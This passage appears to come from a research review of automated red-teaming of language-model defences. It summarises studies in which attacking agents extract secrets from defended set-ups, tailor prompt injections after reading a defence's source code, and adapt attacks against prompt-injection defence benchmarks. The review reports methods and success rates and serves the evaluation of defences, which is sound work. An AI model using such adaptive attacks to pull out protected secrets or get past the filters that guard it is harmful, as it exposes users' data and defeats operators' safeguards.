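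In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set three language models to attack three others in 21 scenarios. Together, the attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also had three times the budget, so some of the gain may come from more attempts. Persistence mattered more than combining attackers, as the success rate rose from 0–1% in the first round to 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds.

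An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence that the defence works when there is a separate reason to expect it to hold. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. One defence used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and this filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacks all came from one system, so they are far from 15,000 independent tests, but there is a separate reason to expect the filter to hold, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion.

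The proposal is therefore reasonable as a minimum, because a successful attack proves that the defence can be broken and looking for one takes little effort. Passing should be treated as weak evidence unless the evaluator can show that the agent was able to attack the defence at all. One way would be to give the agent a copy of the defended model with a planted adversarial example, as Zimmermann and colleagues do for ordinary attacks. For defences of AI agents, human testers are also a useful check, since they succeeded in every scenario in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues.

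### Replications and early users

No independent team appears to have replicated *Claudini*. The closest follow-up is *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which applies the same kind of automated research to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and sets aside cases for the final test.

*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, independently supports the broader idea that agents can adapt attacks to a defence. Coding assistants read the source code of three prompt injection defences, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to each one. Success rates rose by up to 50–60%. This approach is closer to an expert's adaptive attack than *Claudini* is, because the assistants studied how each defence worked.

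*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten prompt injection defences on five models with automatically adapted attacks. Five of the defences had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero on a small OpenAI model, but the adapted attacks got through all of them except Progent. Defences that restrict the system around the model tended to hold up better.

Researchers who design defences have begun to use such tests on their own work. *CoDeL* reports attack success rates of 8.1% and 12.4% against its defence, using *AutoDojo* and a second adaptive suite. *PIPES* (2026) gives the attacker more access, letting it see the reasoning of both the target agent and the defence and rewrite its attack after every failure. In both papers, the agents write attack texts rather than new search algorithms, and the defence's inventors chose the attacker and its budget.

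Agents can write the defences as well. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took turns attacking and repairing control software for a simulated car and a humanoid robot, for eight generations each. The repairs restored some of the failed tasks, but the results didn't show that the software would withstand the next attack.
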